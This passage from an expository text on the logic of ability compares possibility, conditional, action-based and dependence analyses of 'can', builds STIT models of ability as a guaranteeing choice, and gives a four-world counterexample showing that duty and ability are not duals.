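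The card example is harder to fix. If it is right about ordinary "can", then "can" is not a ◇ under any choice of accessible worlds. Kenny suggested using separate operators for possibility and action, which is the idea behind the guarantee analysis in the next section.

### Success by luck and success by decision

Schwarz defends the possibility analysis by distinguishing two readings of "can". In one of his examples, Cyril does not know the digits of π. He can say "3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3", as he can say any short string of digits, but most people would deny that he can recite the first ten digits of π. Since he does both in exactly the same worlds, no choice of accessible worlds can make one of these claims true and the other false. Ranking lucky worlds below others doesn't help either, because Cyril recites π by luck in the same worlds in which he says the string on purpose.

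Schwarz therefore leaves the accessible worlds alone and restricts what counts as doing the act in them:

- S can φ effectively if S does φ in some accessible world.
- S can φ transparently if S does φ transparently in some accessible world.

To do φ transparently is to do it as the result of a decision that gives one good reason to believe that one will do φ if φ is under one's control. The condition about control covers people who underestimate their abilities. Dotty is in a room with a single door, which she wrongly believes is locked. She can open it, and the sentence "Dotty can open the door" has no false reading. Deciding to open it gives her reason to believe that it will open if opening it is in her power, but no reason to believe that it will open.

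Restricting the act is not ad hoc, because we also do it in other conversations. If Tallulah's left arm is paralysed, she can still lift it with her right hand. Yet we naturally say she cannot move her left arm, because we mean moving it with its own muscles.

Only the transparent reading fits the role that ability plays in judgements about duty. Telling someone what they ought to do is a way of advising them, and advice is useless to a person who doesn't know how to follow it. If it would help somebody to hear the first ten digits of π, we can reasonably tell Cyril to say "3, 1, 4" and so on, but not just to recite π. Schwarz argues that an act can be a duty only if the agent knows what doing it would take.

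The distinction between effective and transparent "can" answers both serious objections. On the effective reading, Betsy, a novice at darts, can hit the bullseye. This reading is hard to hear, but Schwarz gives a context for it in which Betsy is recovering from an accident and her friends are discussing which points on the wall she could reach with a dart. In ordinary conversation the transparent reading prevails, and "Betsy can hit the bullseye" is false, since no decision of hers would give her reason to expect a hit. In the card case, there are accessible worlds in which you decide to draw and have reason to believe that the card will be red or black, but none in which you have reason to believe that it will be red, and none in which you have reason to believe that it will be black. So transparent "can" does not distribute over "or", although it still means that a certain kind of world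 exists.

The analysis has two awkward consequences. Suppose a time traveller tells Betsy that if she throws the next dart, she will hit the bullseye. She is now transparently able to hit it, though her aim has not improved. Schwarz accepts this because, on his account, the transparent reading depends on what the agent has reason to believe, not on skill. The second consequence is that someone can do a thing while lacking the transparent ability to do it, so "she wasn't able to do it, but she did" should sound fine. He concedes that it sounds odd and points to linguistic work on the past tense of "able" that might explain why.

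### Ranging over actions

In *Two Puzzles about Ability Can*, Willer also keeps "can" as an existential operator, but over actions instead of worlds. He models an action as the set of worlds compatible with carrying it out. An action is available to an agent who understands well enough how to achieve its outcome.

His example has three worlds. In one, Mary's dart lands in the top half of the board, in another it lands in the lower half, and in the third it misses. She is skilled enough to hit the board but not to aim at a particular half. The set containing the two hits is therefore an action available to her, but neither hit on its own is. "Mary can hit the board" is true because some available action contains only worlds in which she hits it. "Mary can hit the top half" and "Mary can hit the lower half" are both false, which gives the failure of distribution that Kenny described.

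The words "may" and "might" behave differently from the "can" of ability. If Mary may hit the board, it would be strange to say that she may hit neither the top half nor the lower half. Willer explains the contrast by letting "may" and "might" range over single worlds. In any world where Mary hits the board, she hits one half or the other, so the permission has to cover at least one of them. "Can" behaves like "may" when its subject is not an agent. It would be strange to say that a dart can hit the board but can hit neither the top half nor the lower half.

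Willer also tries to explain why "or" sometimes conveys more than distribution. "We can speak Dutch or French with each other" suggests that we can speak either, just as "you may have tea or coffee" seems to allow both drinks. On his account, "or" can join two descriptions of actions, in which case the speaker attributes both abilities, or it can be part of the description of a single outcome, in which case neither ability follows. Listeners tend to take an explicit "or" the first way, so "Mary can hit the top or the bottom of the board" is a misleading report of her skill, whereas "Mary can hit the board" is not. Kenny's point is therefore clearest when the disjunction is implicit in a word, as "top or bottom" is in "board".

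### What would happen if she tried

Another account holds that someone can do φ when they would do φ if they tried, rather than when doing φ is compatible with the facts. This idea goes back to Hume, and G. E. Moore revived it in 1912. Mandelkern and colleagues motivate it with a small child, Susie, who hardly ever hits a dartboard but announces during her parents' game that she can hit the bullseye on this throw. Her hitting it is compatible with the facts, yet her claim is not clearly true.

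Restricting the accessible worlds to normal ones does not help. Susie, a small child, can utter the sentence "The world is everything that is the case", but her doing so would be at least as abnormal as her hitting a bullseye. A conditional about what she would do if she tried does separate the two cases. She would utter the sentence if she tried, but it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that she would hit the bullseye if she tried.

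In the theory of conditionals that they use, due to Robert Stalnaker, "if she tried, she would succeed" is true if she succeeds in the closest world in which she tries, that is, the one most like the actual world. The simple analysis then fails in both directions:

- A skilled golfer misses an easy shot that he was able to make. He did try, so the closest world in which he tries is the actual one, and he fails in it.
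- David is able to breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and do it abnormally.
- Larry has a pathological phobia of red candy and is unable to take one from a bowl. It may still be true that if he tried to take one, he would succeed.

Mandelkern and colleagues repair the analysis by separating the action the agent tries from the action the agent is able to do. S can φ if there is some practically available action A such that, if S tried to do A, S would do φ. The golfer could have made the shot because he would have made it if he had aimed to the right of a certain tree. David can breathe normally because he will do so if he tries to work on a paper. Taking the candy is not practically available to Larry.

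As a rule of thumb, an action is practically available if the agent could reasonably decide on it as a way of doing φ, or as a way of not doing φ. The agent must therefore know, given some description of the situation, that the action has that result. The description may contain all the relevant facts or only those the agent knows, so "able" has an objective and a subjective reading. Suppose Smith, an expert, is playing with darts that are heavier than usual, and doesn't know it. He is able to hit the bullseye on the objective reading, since he only has to compensate for the weight, but not on the subjective one. It is not clearly true on either reading that Susie is able to hit the bullseye, because no throw she might attempt would clearly succeed.

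Distribution still holds on this analysis. There is a single closest world in which Leo tries to draw a card, and in that world the card is either red or black. So he can draw a red card or he can draw a black card, although there may be no fact as to which. On this view, Kenny's example is persuasive because neither half of the disjunction is definitely true. Mandelkern and colleagues add that Kenny may have had general abilities in mind, which a person has if they can do the thing in enough normal situations. Leo can generally draw a card of one colour or the other, but he can't generally draw a red one, and he can't generally draw a black one. Willer replies that both explanations should also make "may" and "might" seem to resist distribution, since these words could just as well come with an unspoken "generally" or be true of neither half in particular, yet they show no sign of resisting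 it.

Success also holds, contrary to Kenny's view. If Susie throws and the dart lands in the bullseye, the closest world in which she tries is the actual one, so she was able to hit it. Mandelkern and colleagues leave open whether the meaning of "can" requires a more than accidental connection between trying and succeeding, though they doubt it.

Larry's case raises a more serious problem. Taking a candy was supposed to be unavailable to him because his phobia is so strong that we cannot really entertain the possibility of his trying. But people can have phobias without knowing it. Suppose Larry is unaware of his, weighs up the options and reasonably decides to take a candy, then finds that he can't bring himself to try. Taking a candy then counts as practically available, and he would succeed if he tried, so the analysis wrongly implies that he is able to take one.

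Trying to do something is already acting, described in a way that leaves open whether one succeeds, so asking whether Larry can try is asking what he can do. If the test for practical availability does not settle whether an agent can try, the analysis still fails on cases like Larry's. If it does, the test is already a theory of ability, and the conditional is redundant.

Mandelkern and colleagues say they want to elucidate ability, not reduce it to something else. That excuses the circularity but does not give the right answer about the unsuspecting Larry. A modeller can get the right answer by leaving the candy out of Larry's set of actions, just as STIT models list an agent's choices without explaining where they come from. The model then assumes some of what the conditional was meant to explain.

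### Neither able nor unable

The dart case is hard because the positive and negative sentences are both wrong. In *Ability as Dependence Modality*, Santorio considers Ava, who is about to throw a dart for the first time. It is wrong to say "Ava is able to hit the target on this throw", since she could hit it only by luck, but it is also wrong to say "Ava is not able to hit the target on this throw", since she might be lucky.

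Santorio concludes that being able to do something entails that it can happen, and that not being able to do it entails that it cannot. Neither converse holds. It can happen that Ava hits the target, but it doesn't follow that she is able to. A statue fixed to its ledge cannot fall, but "the statue is not able to fall" sounds wrong. These judgements conflict with classical logic. If "able" entails "can happen", then by contraposition "cannot happen" should entail "not able", but the statue is a counterexample.

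Presuppositions behave in a similar way. "Ben knows that Clem won" and "Ben doesn't know that Clem won" both convey that Clem won, so negation doesn't affect that part of the meaning. Santorio suggests that "able" has a component of this kind, though perhaps not strictly a presupposition, which requires that whether the subject succeeds depends on the subject. If it doesn't, the sentence is neither true nor false.

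He spells out dependence in terms of causal sufficiency, using a model with six variables, each of which is 1 for yes or 0 for no. I is whether Ava intends to throw, S whether she is skilled, C whether chance favours her, B whether the background conditions are favourable, T whether she throws well and H whether she hits the target. Two equations connect them:

T = min(I, max(S, C))

H = min(B, T)

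She throws well if she intends to throw and is either skilled or lucky, and she hits the target if she throws well in favourable conditions. Suppose she intends to throw and conditions are good. Then I and B are both 1, and the equations reduce to H = max(S, C). If she is skilled, H is 1 whatever the value of C, so her skill is sufficient for a hit and "able" is true. If she is unskilled, H equals C, so nothing about her settles the outcome and she is neither able nor unable. If instead a gale would blow any dart off course, B is 0, so H is 0 whatever the other values are, and "not able" is true.

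Sufficiency is not enough for ability, however. Dependence concerns a range of worlds that keep the subject's own features, the laws of nature and some background facts, but let other circumstances vary. For "able" to be true, the subject must succeed in every world in that range, and at least one of those worlds must be compatible with the actual circumstances. Santorio illustrates the first requirement with Ben, a mediocre player whose friend, a magician, will steer his dart to the target. Ben cannot miss, but on at least one natural reading he is not able to hit the target, because his throw may miss in worlds without the magician's help.

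What counts as background varies with the context. "Ava is able to win the lottery" sounds odd if the lottery is fair, but listeners may accept it if only people whose names start with "A" can win. To explain the change, Santorio lets the background include the fact that Ava's ticket is drawn. This explanation is coherent, but the theory is so flexible that it is hard to refute without an independent rule for what belongs in the background.

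Santorio's theory allows subjects that are not agents, whereas Willer restricts the "can" of ability to agents. The conditional analysis can cover a lift that is able to carry 3,000 pounds, but a person must do the trying, as in "If somebody tried to load it and send it up, it would carry the weight." Santorio prefers to separate ability from agency altogether, since an algorithm may be able to approximate the solutions of an equation without trying to do anything.

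Willer obtains a similar gap by giving "can" and "can't" separate conditions. "She can hit the bullseye" requires an available action that results in a hit in all of its worlds. "She can't hit the bullseye" requires that no available action result in a hit in any of its worlds. A beginner whose dart might land anywhere on the board meets neither condition. The condition for "can't" explains why "Mary cannot hit the bullseye, but she might" sounds contradictory.

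The table gives the results for a beginner on a single throw. The last column covers the case where she throws and happens to hit the bullseye.

| Theory | What being able to hit the bullseye requires | "She is able" | "She is not able" | Was she able, if the dart goes in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility analysis | a hit in some world compatible with the relevant facts | true | false | yes |
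| Schwarz, effective reading | the same | true | false | yes |
| Schwarz, transparent reading | an accessible world in which she hits it by a decision that gives her reason to expect a hit | false | true | no |
| Willer | an available action that contains only hits | not accepted | not accepted | not accepted |
| Mandelkern and colleagues | an available action that would lead to a hit if she tried it | indeterminate | indeterminate | yes |
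| Santorio | a hit that depends on her own features | neither true nor false | neither true nor false | neither true nor false |

A two-valued logic cannot reproduce the gap in the last three rows, because ¬ABLE φ is true whenever ABLE φ is not true. If ABLE requires more than possibility, such a logic must count the beginner as unable to hit the bullseye, as Schwarz's transparent reading does. ¬ABLE φ is then weaker than the English "she can't", because it is compatible with her doing φ by luck.

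## Modelling ability as a choice that guarantees the result

On the possibility analysis, a beginner at darts is able to hit the bullseye because a lucky throw could land there. A stronger analysis requires her to have a choice that leaves no room for a miss:

- ABLE φ is true at a world w if the moment of w contains a choice in all of whose worlds φ is true.

In symbols this is ◇[i]φ. Being able to do something then means being able to guarantee it regardless of chance and what other people do. From here on, ABLE has this meaning.

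### From Kenny's suggestion to "seeing to it that"

The analysis starts from Kenny's suggestion to use separate operators for possibility and action. In the passage Mandelkern quotes, "I can bring it about that p" becomes ◇Dp, where D stands for "bring it about that".

The separation helps with the pack of cards only if D is strong enough that D(p ∨ q) does not imply Dp ∨ Dq. This is because ◇ distributes over "or", so ◇(Dp ∨ Dq) implies ◇Dp ∨ ◇Dq. Someone who draws a red card unseen must therefore count as bringing it about that the card is red or black, but not as bringing it about that it is red.

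Mark Brown developed a semantics with this feature in 1988. Mandelkern (2024), in his seminar notes *Week 2*, quotes Brown's explanation that "I can bring it about that A" means that some action open to me would assure A. An action need not fix every detail of what follows, so Brown represents it by a cluster of worlds, one for each way it might turn out. Each world has access to clusters instead of single worlds, and "I can bring it about that A" is true at a world if A is true throughout at least one cluster accessible from it. Logicians call models of this kind neighbourhood models.

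Actions and their outcomes can each be quantified with "some" or "every", which gives four combinations. Brown has an operator for each, and Bentzen (2009), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, translates these operators into STIT. The last three columns of the table show how they apply to Nora in her locked room, where she can dial Tom's number or leave the phone alone.

| Brown's word | φ is true in | In STIT | The door is locked | Nora dials | Tom learns of the delay |
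|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| will | every outcome of every action | □[i]φ | yes | no | no |
| can | every outcome of some action | ◇[i]φ | yes | yes | no |
| might | some outcome of every action | □⟨i⟩φ | yes | no | yes |
| might (weaker) | some outcome of some action | ◇⟨i⟩φ | yes | yes | yes |

The stronger "might" is the dual of "can", so φ might happen whatever the agent does exactly when the agent cannot prevent it. Nora can dial, but it isn't true that she might dial whatever she does, because she won't dial if she leaves the phone alone. Tom might learn of the delay whatever she does, but she cannot ensure it. Bentzen admits that English does not reserve different words for the two kinds of "might". In STIT every world of the moment belongs to some choice, so "will" is equivalent to □φ and the weaker "might" to ◇φ. Only "can" and the stronger "might", which combine "some" with "every",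 express something that □ and ◇ do not.

Mandelkern points out that Brown's "can" needs only ordinary accessibility relations if we add a new world for each cluster, with access to exactly the worlds in that cluster. "Can" then becomes ◇□, an ordinary diamond followed by an ordinary box. Each operator obeys the laws of a normal modal logic, although their combination does not. This makes the account of English less uniform, because "can" now has a more complex structure than "may", whereas Kratzer gave all modal words the same kind of meaning.

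According to Bentzen, Brown rebuilt his analysis in 1992 from two normal operators, one for possibility and one for action, and took up David Lewis's suggestion that accessibility for the action operator could be an equivalence relation. Accessibility for the STIT operator [i] is also an equivalence relation. Horty then expressed Brown's "can" as ◇[i]φ.

Belnap and Horty (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, also changed the time at which an agent acts. Herzig and colleagues explain that in Belnap and Perloff's original operator, an agent now sees to it that φ if the agent's earlier choice guaranteed φ and φ could otherwise have been false. So if Nora dialled a minute ago, she would now be seeing to it that Tom's phone is ringing. Belnap and Horty's operator concerns the agent's present choice, which is the one that matters for what Nora is able to do at half past eleven. The operator [i] simplifies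 theirs by dropping the requirement that φ could have been false.

### Kenny's principles again

Three small models show which of the principles Kenny discussed still hold. Each model is a single moment with two choices. In the last one, Nora's battery has enough charge for one call, and a colleague may or may not make the other.

| Agent | Choice | Worlds in the choice |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner at darts | throw | a bullseye; a miss |
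| | put the dart down | no throw |
| Someone with a shuffled pack | draw a card | a red card; a black card |
| | leave the pack alone | no card |
| Nora | ring Tom | both Tom's and the caretaker's phones ring; only Tom's rings |
| | ring the caretaker | both phones ring; only the caretaker's rings |

Success, φ → ABLE φ, fails in the darts model. Suppose the beginner throws and hits the bullseye. Her choice also contained a miss, and her other choice contained no throw at all, so no choice guaranteed a bullseye and she was not able to hit one. Two weaker principles still hold:

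[i]φ → ABLE φ → ◇φ

If an agent sees to something, she is able to do it, a principle that Herzig and colleagues call "do implies can". If she is able to do it, it is possible. It was possible for the lucky beginner to hit the bullseye, but she was not able to, which may explain why people hesitate over whether she could do it.

Ability does not distribute over "or" in the card model. Drawing guarantees a card that is red or black, so ABLE(r ∨ b) is true. But neither choice guarantees a particular colour, so ABLE r and ABLE b are both false.

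The model of Nora's battery concerns combined abilities:

(ABLE φ ∧ ABLE ψ) → ABLE(φ ∧ ψ)

She is able to make Tom's phone ring, and she is able to make the caretaker's phone ring. Both phones may ring if the colleague helps, but neither of her choices guarantees that both will. Each ability depends on a different choice, and she can make only one of those choices.

In the lecture slides *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, Pacuit (2011) lists this principle among those that fail for ability and notes that the corresponding principle for □ is valid in every model. If two statements are each true in all accessible worlds, so is their conjunction, and duties combine in the same way under the ideal-world clause. ABLE is therefore not a box under any accessibility relation. It is not a diamond either, because it does not distribute over "or", so it cannot be one half of an ordinary pair of duals.

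### What a guarantee leaves out

Kenny's darts player needs luck in how a choice turns out, but Kenny himself needs luck in which choice he makes when he spells "seize", because he does not know whether to write "ei" or "ie". Writing "ei" is one of his choices and guarantees the correct spelling, so he is able to spell the word correctly by the clause for ABLE, although he denied that he could. Merging the two spellings into one choice, "guess", which could turn out right or wrong, would avoid this result, but it would also falsely imply that Kenny is unable to write "ei".

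Schwarz's example of Cyril and the digits of π raises the same problem. In *Ability, control, and chance*, Schwarz argues that the strong reading of "can" requires epistemic control, whereas the guarantee clause captures a kind of control that doesn't involve knowledge. To express that Kenny cannot spell "seize", a logic must also represent what he knows about his choices, which a later section covers.

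Another of Kenny's examples involves no luck. Pope Pius XII gave American servicemen a speech in English that he had learned by heart with the help of an elocutionist, though he could not speak English. He could rely on getting through it, so by the guarantee clause he was able to speak English on that occasion, even though he lacked the general ability.

Kenny thought that all abilities are general and that nobody has an ability to do something on just one occasion. Pacuit quotes Brown's reply that a person may be able to take an opportunity that comes only once, and may be to blame for taking it or for letting it pass. Mandelkern gives the example of someone who is usually confined to bed but will be allowed out next Tuesday, and so will be able to meet a friend at noon that day. Nora's duty depends on this kind of ability. She promised to be at the station at a particular time, and her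 general ability to walk there is not enough if she is behind a locked door.

A more serious worry is that guarantees are rare. Mandelkern considers a good darts player who often hits the bullseye but has no throw that guarantees a hit. The clause implies that she is unable to hit it, which few people would say. Or suppose someone will win if the card she is about to draw is a club. She has no choice that guarantees a win, yet it would be wrong for her to say "I can't win". In both cases ¬ABLE φ is weaker than the English "can't".

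One could ignore the worlds in which a good player misses, as long as she hits in enough others. Mandelkern doubts that this works when the chance of failure is substantial, as it is with the card. Still, the clause gives sensible results only if the modeller decides which accidents are too remote to include. Even if the caretaker unlocked the door, Nora might twist her ankle on the stairs, and a model that included this world would make her unable to get to the station. For the card, it is better to accept that ¬ABLE φ means "has no choice that guarantees φ" and to translate "I can't win" as ¬◇φ.

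### Leaving out what is already settled

ABLE φ still implies ABLE(φ ∨ ψ), because a choice that guarantees φ also guarantees anything that follows from φ. Every agent is therefore able to bring about every tautology, as Kenny complained in his example about Moscow. The same holds for whatever is settled, so Nora is "able" to see to it that the door is locked.

*Dynamic Modality in a Possible Worlds Framework* (2012), an essay on Brown's theory, adapts a sharper example from Benjamin Schnieder. Susan, a good shot, is standing with a gun in front of Tim, the last Tasmanian tiger. She can seemingly bring it about that the species is extinct. But the species is extinct if and only if Tim and every other Tasmanian tiger are dead. It follows by weakening that Susan can bring it about that every other Tasmanian tiger is dead, although she has no influence over tigers that died before she came along.

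The deliberative operator of *The deliberative stit*, [i]ᵈφ, is defined as [i]φ ∧ ◇¬φ and avoids this result. Deliberative ability is then ◇[i]ᵈφ. Since the truth value of ◇¬φ does not vary within a moment, this formula is equivalent to ABLE φ ∧ ◇¬φ, which means that the agent has a choice that guarantees φ and that φ is not already settled. Under this definition, Susan can make the species extinct but cannot make the other tigers dead, and Kenny's President cannot bring about a tautology.

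The drawback is that the operator is no longer closed under weakening. Nora deliberatively sees to it that she dials and the door is locked, since that conjunction would have been false if she had left the phone alone, but she does not deliberatively see to it that the door is locked. So if an agent is able to bring about φ, we can no longer infer that the agent is able to bring about φ's conjuncts or its other logical consequences. The rule that turns every theorem φ into [i]ᵈφ fails too, so [i]ᵈ is not a normal operator.

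The lost inference holds again with one extra premise, ◇¬ψ. If an agent has the deliberative ability to bring about φ, φ cannot be true without ψ, and ψ might be false, then the agent also has the deliberative ability to bring about ψ. A designer can also keep the simple operator in the proofs and add ◇¬φ wherever a vacuous ability would cause a problem, which is a reason to leave ABLE φ as ◇[i]φ.

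The deliberative operator does not remove the essay's second example. Suppose the shortest distance over which I can control my arm is from a to b, and c lies between them. Moving my arm from a to b amounts to moving it from a to c and then from c to b, so by weakening I am able to move it from a to c. This also holds on the deliberative version, because I could have kept my arm still. The result is harmless, because my arm does move from a to c on its way to b. The argument does not imply that I can stop at c, which I cannot do.

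Dag Elgesem's logic excludes tautologies in another way. As Herzig and colleagues describe it, ability is a basic notion there, and a function assigns to each world and goal the worlds in which the agent realises an ability to bring the goal about. The agent has the ability if the function assigns at least one world, and it assigns none to a goal that is true everywhere. The deliberative clause rules out both an ability to make two and two equal four and Nora's ability to bring it about that the door is locked when it already is. Elgesem's condition rules out only the first, because the door's being locked is settled in Nora's moment but not true in every world of the model.

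### Refraining

An agent who leaves an ability unused may be refraining, which is more than not acting. STIT expresses it by placing one "sees to it that" inside another:

[i]¬[i]φ

On this definition, an agent refrains from φ when she sees to it that she does not see to φ, written [i]¬[i]φ. With the simple operator, however, this formula is equivalent to ¬[i]φ. If Nora's choice does not guarantee φ, that fact holds in every world of that choice, so she sees to it. Nora therefore counts as refraining from being at the station even when she is locked in her room.

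The deliberative operator gives a better result. If both occurrences of [i] become [i]ᵈ, the formula is true just when two conditions hold:

¬[i]ᵈφ ∧ ◇[i]ᵈφ

Bentzen defines refraining from φ as not seeing to φ while having the deliberative ability to do so. If Nora leaves the phone alone, she refrains from dialling, because she could have dialled. She does not refrain from going to the station, because none of her choices would get her there. Only the deliberative version of ability distinguishes a person who breaks a promise by staying put from one who cannot keep it.

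Refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing. Herzig and colleagues report this for both the simple and the deliberative operator. In the deliberative case, Nora refrains from refraining from dialling if she could have refrained but did not. Because she could have refrained, she was able to dial, and because she did not refrain, she dialled. Conversely, if she deliberatively saw to it that she dialled, some other choice would have left her not dialling, so she could have refrained but did not.

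### Becoming able

Kenny's remaining objection was that being able to learn German does not imply being able to speak it. The guarantee clause does not block this inference within a single moment:

ABLE ABLE φ → ABLE φ

To see why, suppose that ABLE ABLE φ is true. Then some choice contains only worlds in which ABLE φ is true. In each of these worlds, some choice guarantees φ. The worlds belong to the same moment and share the same choices, so the agent is already able to bring about φ. Conversely, if ABLE φ is true at one world of the moment, it is true at all of them, so any choice guarantees it. ABLE ABLE φ is therefore equivalent to ABLE φ.

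The collapse takes a different form on the deliberative version. Being able to become able would require that one might not have the ability, but whether one has an ability is settled at each moment. So ◇[i]ᵈ◇[i]ᵈφ is false for every φ, and nobody can acquire an ability.

Neither result covers learning, which changes the choices a person has later. Modelling learning requires a tree of successive moments. Let g stand for "Kenny speaks German" and F for "in three years' time". At the first moment, Kenny can enrol in a German course or not. Suppose that enrolling guarantees that in three years he will be at a moment where speaking German is one of his choices. ABLE g is false now, because none of his present choices guarantees that he speaks German today, but ABLE F ABLE g is true.

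ABLE F g is still false. When the three years are over, Kenny may choose to say nothing, so no choice he makes now guarantees that he will speak German then. But he can make sure of it by enrolling now and choosing to speak later. To count this as an ability, a logic has to quantify over plans that cover several moments instead of over single choices.

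## Testing whether duty and ability are duals

Now that both operators have precise clauses, we can test the assumption behind the faulty inference about Nora, which is that duty and ability are duals:

MUST φ ↔ ¬ABLE ¬φ

By this equation, having a duty to do something is the same as being unable not to do it.

### Why the equation is tempting

English uses "can" and "must" for several pairs of notions. Simonelli (2020), in *The Normative/Agentive Correspondence*, separates three:

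| What the words concern | "can" | "must" |
|---|---|---|
| how things could be | possible | necessary |
| norms | permitted | obligatory |
| agency | able | compelled |

Simonelli holds that in every row "must" is equivalent to "cannot not". Treating duty and ability as duals, however, takes "must" from the row on norms and "can" from the row on agency. A later section considers whether Simonelli's equivalence holds for ability and compulsion.

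It is easy to miss when an argument uses "can't" in two senses, as in this one: Nora can't be at the station at noon; what you can't do, you mustn't do; so Nora mustn't be at the station at noon. The general premise is a truism if "can't" means "are not permitted to", but the premise about Nora is true only if "can't" means "is unable to".

Duty has long been compared with necessity. Islamic thinkers were doing so by the tenth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Deontic Logic*. MAY corresponds to ◇ here, so the comparison supports MUST φ ↔ ¬MAY ¬φ. It adds to the temptation to treat duty and ability as duals, but it gives no reason to replace MAY with ABLE.

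### What follows from the equation

Some of the consequences need only propositional logic:

| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MUST φ ↔ ¬ABLE ¬φ | the equation |
| 2 | MUST ¬φ ↔ ¬ABLE φ | line 1 with ¬φ for φ, cancelling the double negation |
| 3 | ABLE φ → MAY φ | line 2 from left to right, contraposed |
| 4 | ¬ABLE φ → MUST ¬φ | line 2 from right to left |
| 5 | (MUST φ ∧ ¬ABLE φ) → (MUST φ ∧ MUST ¬φ) | line 4 |
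| 6 | MUST φ → ¬MUST ¬φ | axiom D |
| 7 | MUST φ → ABLE φ | lines 2 and 6 |

Line 3 makes everything an agent can do permissible, so anyone able to steal a bicycle may steal it. It also means that nobody can break a duty by choice, so duties could go unmet only through bad luck. Suppose Nora has a duty that φ and sees to it that φ is false. Since doing implies being able, she is able to bring about ¬φ, and by line 1 she had no duty that φ after all.

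By line 4, anything an agent cannot do is forbidden. A beginner at darts, who has no throw that guarantees a bullseye, would have a duty not to hit one. By line 5, an agent who cannot meet a duty also has a conflicting duty. If Nora has promised to be at the station but is locked in, she would have both a duty to be there and a duty not to be there.

Axiom D rules out such conflicts, but the result is no better. Nora's inability still gives MUST ¬g by line 4, and D then gives ¬MUST g. So when the caretaker turns the key, Nora's duty to keep the promise is replaced by a duty to break it.

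Line 7 turns axiom D into "ought implies can", but this is not a good reason to accept the equation, because the usual principle is much weaker. As van Berkel and Lyon put it, agents are not obliged to do what they can't do, which is ¬ABLE φ → ¬MUST φ. Line 4 moves the "not" inside the duty operator, giving MUST ¬φ. Someone tied to a chair is excused from opening the window, but she would do nothing wrong if the ropes gave way and she opened it.

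Applied to the four statements about Nora and her phone, the equation gives these results:

| φ | ABLE φ | ABLE ¬φ | Status of φ under the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora dials Tom's number | yes | yes | optional |
| Tom's phone rings | yes | no | a duty |
| Nora is at the station at noon | no | yes | forbidden |
| Tom learns of the delay | no | no | both a duty and forbidden |

Dialling is optional here, whatever she owes Tom, because she can either dial or not dial. His phone ringing is her duty only because she has no way to keep it silent. The last row also violates the traditional classification, on which everything is exactly one of obligatory, optional and forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Deontic Logic* notes that this classification is equivalent to axiom D, given the usual definitions and the rule that logically equivalent statements have the same status.

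### A counterexample with four worlds

We need not accept these results, because the clauses for MUST and ABLE do not make the equation valid. Nora's four worlds give a counterexample. Let i be Nora, q be "Nora dials Tom's number" and p be "Tom learns of the delay".

- The moment consists of w1, w2, w3 and w4.
- Her choices are {w1, w2}, in which she dials, and {w3, w4}, in which she leaves the phone alone.
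- The ideal worlds, from the standpoint of all four worlds, are w1 and w2.
- q is true at w1 and w2, and p is true at w1 and w3.

| Formula | w1 | w2 | w3 | w4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q | true | true | false | false |
| p | true | false | true | false |
| [i]q | true | true | false | false |
| [i]¬q | false | false | true | true |
| [i]p | false | false | false | false |
| [i]¬p | false | false | false | false |
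| ABLE q | true | true | true | true |
| ABLE ¬q | true | true | true | true |
| ABLE p | false | false | false | false |
| ABLE ¬p | false | false | false | false |
| MUST q | true | true | true | true |
| MUST ¬q | false | false | false | false |
| MUST p | false | false | false | false |
| MUST ¬p | false | false | false | false |

Whether a formula with [i] is true at a world depends on the choice that contains the world. The formula [i]q is true at w1 and w2 because q is true at both, and [i]¬q is true at w3 and w4 because q is false at both. Each choice contains one world where p is true and one where it is false, so neither [i]p nor [i]¬p is true at any world.

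ABLE φ is true throughout the moment if [i]φ is true somewhere in it. Nora is therefore able to dial and able not to dial, but she can guarantee neither that Tom learns of the delay nor that he doesn't. MUST depends only on w1 and w2. Since q is true at both, Nora has a duty to dial. But p is true at w1 and false at w2, so she has no duty that Tom learn of the delay and no duty that he not learn of it.

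The equation fails in both directions. MUST q is true although Nora is able not to dial, so a duty does not imply that the agent is unable to do otherwise. ¬ABLE ¬p is true although MUST p is false, so being unable to prevent something does not imply a duty that it happen. The instance for ¬p also fails, because Nora is unable to ensure that Tom learns of the delay but has no duty that he remain ignorant. Inability therefore does not imply prohibition. Of the four instances, only MUST ¬q ↔ ¬ABLE q is true, because both of its sides are false.

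Adding the usual conditions on ideal worlds does not make the equation valid, because the model already meets D1 to D5. Its ideal worlds are the same from every world of the moment, there is at least one, all lie inside the moment, and together they make up one whole choice. Van Berkel and Lyon compare the logics given by all sixteen combinations of D2 to D5 and find that the one with D2, D3 and D4 contains the theorems of all the others. The equation is not a theorem of that logic, so it is not a theorem of any of the sixteen.

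The model also satisfies MUST φ → ABLE φ for every φ, because dialling guarantees whatever is true at both w1 and w2. A designer can therefore accept that agents are able to do whatever they have a duty to do without accepting that duty and ability are duals.

### Why the equation fails

MUST p is true when p holds in all ideal worlds, whereas ABLE p is true when some available choice guarantees p in all its outcomes. The operators therefore differ both in which worlds matter and in how they quantify over them. Two changes to the model show that either difference alone is enough to make the duality fail.

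Suppose first that all four worlds are ideal, so that both operators quantify over the same worlds. MUST φ then means □φ. Nora still cannot guarantee that Tom stays ignorant, so ¬ABLE ¬p is true, but □p is false. Since the worlds are the same, the equation fails because of the quantifiers.

If w1 and w2 are again the only ideal worlds, but Nora has full control because each world is a choice of its own, then ABLE φ means ◇φ. The proposition p is no longer a counterexample, because she can make sure that Tom doesn't learn of the delay. But MUST q is still true, and she is still able not to dial. This time the equation fails because only some of the available worlds are ideal.

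With both changes together, MUST φ means □φ and ABLE φ means ◇φ, so the equation holds. No other arrangement of choices and ideal worlds makes it hold for every φ, as a short argument shows:

- Let φ be true at exactly the ideal worlds. Then MUST φ is true, so by the equation no choice guarantees ¬φ. Every choice therefore contains an ideal world.
- Let u be any ideal world, and let φ be true everywhere except at u. Then MUST φ is false, so by the equation some choice guarantees ¬φ. Since φ is false only at u, that choice contains u and nothing else.

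Every ideal world is thus a whole choice by itself, and every choice contains an ideal world, so each choice consists of a single ideal world. The equation holds only for an agent who controls every detail of what happens and has no opportunity to do wrong. An exercise in the textbook chapter *Deontic Logic* describes an extreme case, in which fatalism is true and only the actual world is open. If that world also counts as the best available, then φ, MUST φ and ABLE φ are all equivalent.

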